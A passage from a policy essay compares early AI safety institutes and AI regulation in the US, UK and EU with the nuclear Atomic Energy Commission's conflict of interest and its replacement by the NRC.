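| US AI Safety Institute, 1 November 2023 | Renamed, 3 June 2025 | 19 months and 2 days |

The nuclear interval is about sixteen times as long as the AI intervals, but this doesn't show that AI institutions change sixteen times as fast, because the intervals end in different kinds of change. In the nuclear case Congress was correcting a conflict of interest, while in the AI cases governments were moving away from safety.

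The optimists' claim that AI safety institutions came early has a similar problem, because it compares an AI tester with an independent nuclear regulator. Nuclear power did better on how soon officials could check a product and refuse to allow it. Congress required licences before any private company had a power reactor to run, whereas the AI institutes appeared almost a year after ChatGPT and still can't refuse anything. Nuclear power did take two decades to get a safety agency with no duty to promote the technology. The UK institute arguably had no such duty when it was founded, although it has always shared a department with promoters of AI, and the US institute has had one since June 2025.

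The optimists can fairly claim only that two governments were paying specialists to look for catastrophic dangers in AI within a year of its becoming a mass product, and that a network for the same work had ten members by the end of 2024.

Critics can also read too much into the dates. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) lists the two renamings and the changing summit titles as part of a "verification retreat" and adds that each shift had an independent cause, but the causes were not that independent. The revocation, the Paris declaration and both renamings took place within 134 days, starting on the day Trump returned to office. He or his commerce secretary made two of the changes, and Britain may have chosen its institute's new name partly to stay on good terms with him. France had its own reasons for wanting a summit about investment, but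 the four events are still closer to one piece of evidence than four. They show how exposed young institutions are to an election, but provide little evidence about whether safety bodies decay when politics is calm.

### What an early start is worth

An early institute can hire people and learn to test models before there is an emergency. If its staff and methods survive a renaming, so does much of that value. This is the optimists' best reply to the critics, and the record partly supports it. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than forty evaluations. It also ran the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who regularly gave feedback on the tests, according to NIST. When Anthropic had to show that Fable's safeguards worked, the government already had people who could check.

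The public gets much less from this arrangement, because nobody outside the administration can act on an unpublished result or tell whether the tests are any good.

Optimists can also point out that pre-release review returned. Trump signed the June order just over sixteen months after revoking Biden's, whereas critics of the AEC waited two decades for their correction. That same month, his officials asked OpenAI to limit a new model to approved users. Semafor described the request as cementing a shift to "AI interventionism". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

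A Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the White House was reviewing a plan for an independent AI regulator, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as does FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had just published a similar proposal for companies to submit models up to thirty days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the models in the United States, which would have come close to a licence. In September, though, Trump settled for the voluntary accord.

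Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought a body of this kind could work if Congress and the companies designed it well. They compared companies paying for their own evaluation with the credit-rating agencies whose failures helped undermine public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They proposed separating three jobs from the beginning: neutral money would fund the standards, companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. They also wanted companies to commit money and model access together for several years, so that nobody could quietly withdraw either.

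This is structural separation at the design stage, which nuclear power never had. It would be much easier than splitting an agency that already has its own laboratories, allies in Congress and half-built projects. It would also depend on a science of evaluation that barely exists. Nguyen and colleagues admit that early evaluations could support only provisional confidence, because benchmarks become less useful over time and models change after testing.

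The return of review in 2026 is therefore encouraging but not very reassuring. The new review was voluntary and concerned with hacking, and it came after powerful models had frightened officials. An early institute may have helped them respond, but it did not stop them from abolishing the reporting rule.

The nuclear conflict of interest was eventually fixed, and most of the structure survives. But some of the fix is being undone, and AI is one reason. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects to Trump's 2025 orders, which shortened licensing deadlines and asked the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation limits. It argues that both departments have reasons to speed up AI. Guerra and Khlaaf add that AI companies are investing directly in the nuclear firms they expect to power their data centres, which may compromise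 those firms' safety culture. Neither worry proves that a reactor has become less safe, but both show that a fix can still need defending fifty years later.

Twenty years is also a long time in AI. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in roughly six months, about as long as the AEC's hearing on reactor cooling was in session. Some AI mistakes are easier to reverse than a badly sited power station. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, for example, but open models can't be withdrawn this way.

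### Which outside checks exist for AI

The AEC did not correct itself. Opponents used public hearings and courts, its own experts disagreed with it under oath, and outsiders eventually obtained the documents. AI has weaker versions of most of these checks.

Neither the United States nor Britain requires a public hearing before a company releases a model. Legislators can question officials, but outsiders can't cross-examine the people who tested a particular system, the way the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined the AEC's experts. People harmed by AI can go to court, though suing a developer may be difficult. The EU has retreated from its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made such claims easier, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes this as one sign of a general turn towards innovation.

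Documents are harder to obtain than they were in 1973. The Freedom of Information Act still applies, but it exempts classified material and trade secrets, and the June order classifies the hacking benchmark and promises companies confidentiality. Even the AEC's unclassified accident study took eight years to become public.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some protection to whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. It doesn't help staff at CAISI, whose former colleagues would speak to the Associated Press only anonymously.

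SB 53 is one of four laws that now bind developers more than any federal rule does. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply similar duties from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

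The European Union's AI Act goes furthest of these laws. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A year later the European Commission gained the power to make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine one that refuses. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the AEC's power over reactors.

Europe has also slowed down. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those dates are sixteen and twelve months later than planned. The Commission also set up the AI Office both to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and to support European AI development, so Europe has its own dual mandate,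 backed by legal power.

None of the four laws makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. But the laws, unlike the institutes, don't depend on the continued interest of a president or minister. In California, for example, a company that breaks its published framework risks a fine regardless of who runs the Commerce Department.

Congress could still override the American state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. A single national rule would spare companies from following several state rules, and a good federal law would protect people in every state. But in its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that Congress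 might remove state laws at once, while the federal system that replaces them takes years to build. It also noted that the framework would leave the US institute to work out later how to measure loss of control, together with the companies it measures.

The draft Act also defines independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that would check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) supports the idea but warns that companies could capture such bodies if legislators require checks without designing the checkers carefully.

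Another proposal would give the US institute influence over liability. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wants it to identify the industry's best safety practices. A company that met them would be shielded from liability under state law for that type of risk. Liccardo would also add whistleblower protections and "fire walls on political influence", according to an article published by his office. The institute would need these safeguards because it already has a mandate to resist burdensome regulation abroad, and it would now also decide which companies are shielded from liability at home. Its conflict of interest, which is modest while it only does testing, would become much more serious, as it was at the AEC.

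### Who has drawn the comparison

Writers on AI often draw on nuclear history, but mostly on its international side. Many of the works cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concern arms control or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman cited the agency as a precedent in his May 2023 Senate testimony.

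Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic are among the few who recommend the AEC's own law as a model for AI. In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), they argue that the 1954 Act gave the country one clear federal regime that encouraged commercial development and helped it compete with the Soviet Union. Congress did intend the Act to do this, and utilities did build reactors under it. But they also credit the framework with keeping nuclear technology safe for generations. For most of that time the regulator was the NRC, so part of that safety record came after Congress had removed the arrangement they recommend.

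OODA Loop draws the opposite lesson and treats the AEC as a warning against nationalising AI. It argues that the government put weapons first and neglected electricity that could have cost consumers almost nothing. Weapons did dominate the agency's budget for years, but the claim about cheap electricity is doubtful because most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plants. The AEC's trouble with safety also grew after private companies entered the industry, so public ownership doesn't explain it.

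Others would rather copy the NRC. At the same 2023 hearing, Altman agreed that the NRC was a "great analogy" for the AI regulation he wanted. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* called the idea terrible and predicted that it would hold back innovation without reducing the risks much. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, also cited the NRC when he told the Bucks County Beacon that AI needed an agency stronger than the Commerce Department's division. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed moving the institute out of Commerce and giving it a structure like the Securities and Exchange Commission's, funded by fees from the companies it regulates. The group accepts that the move would have drawbacks as well as benefits, and that Congress might reasonably leave the institute where it is.

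The AEC's dual mandate has defenders too. Devanney, who writes only about nuclear power, thinks the Americans, French and Japanese "had it right the first time" when the same officials promoted reactors and judged their safety. Like Rod Adams, he complains that a safety-only regulator ignores the harm done by coal, and he expects "guaranteed stagnation" if that regulator also makes the final decision. France supports his view, since it built a large reactor fleet while its safety office was part of the industry ministry, but Japan counts against it, because the Fukushima meltdowns happened under the arrangement he praises.

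His argument also depends on the regulator having the final decision. CAISI and its British counterpart can't stop a release, so they can't cause the stagnation he fears and don't need a duty to promote AI to prevent it.
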